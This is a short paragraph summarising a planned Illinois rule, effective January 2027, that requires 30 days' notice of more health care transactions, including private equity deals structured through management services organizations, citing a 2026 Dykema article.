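Some US states want earlier notice of deals. From January 2027, Illinois will require 30 days' notice of more health care deals, including those by private equity owners that work through management services organizations (MSOs), according to Dykema's *Illinois Expands Governmental Oversight on Private Equity Investments in Healthcare* (2026). The rule doesn't apply to accounting practices or letting agencies.
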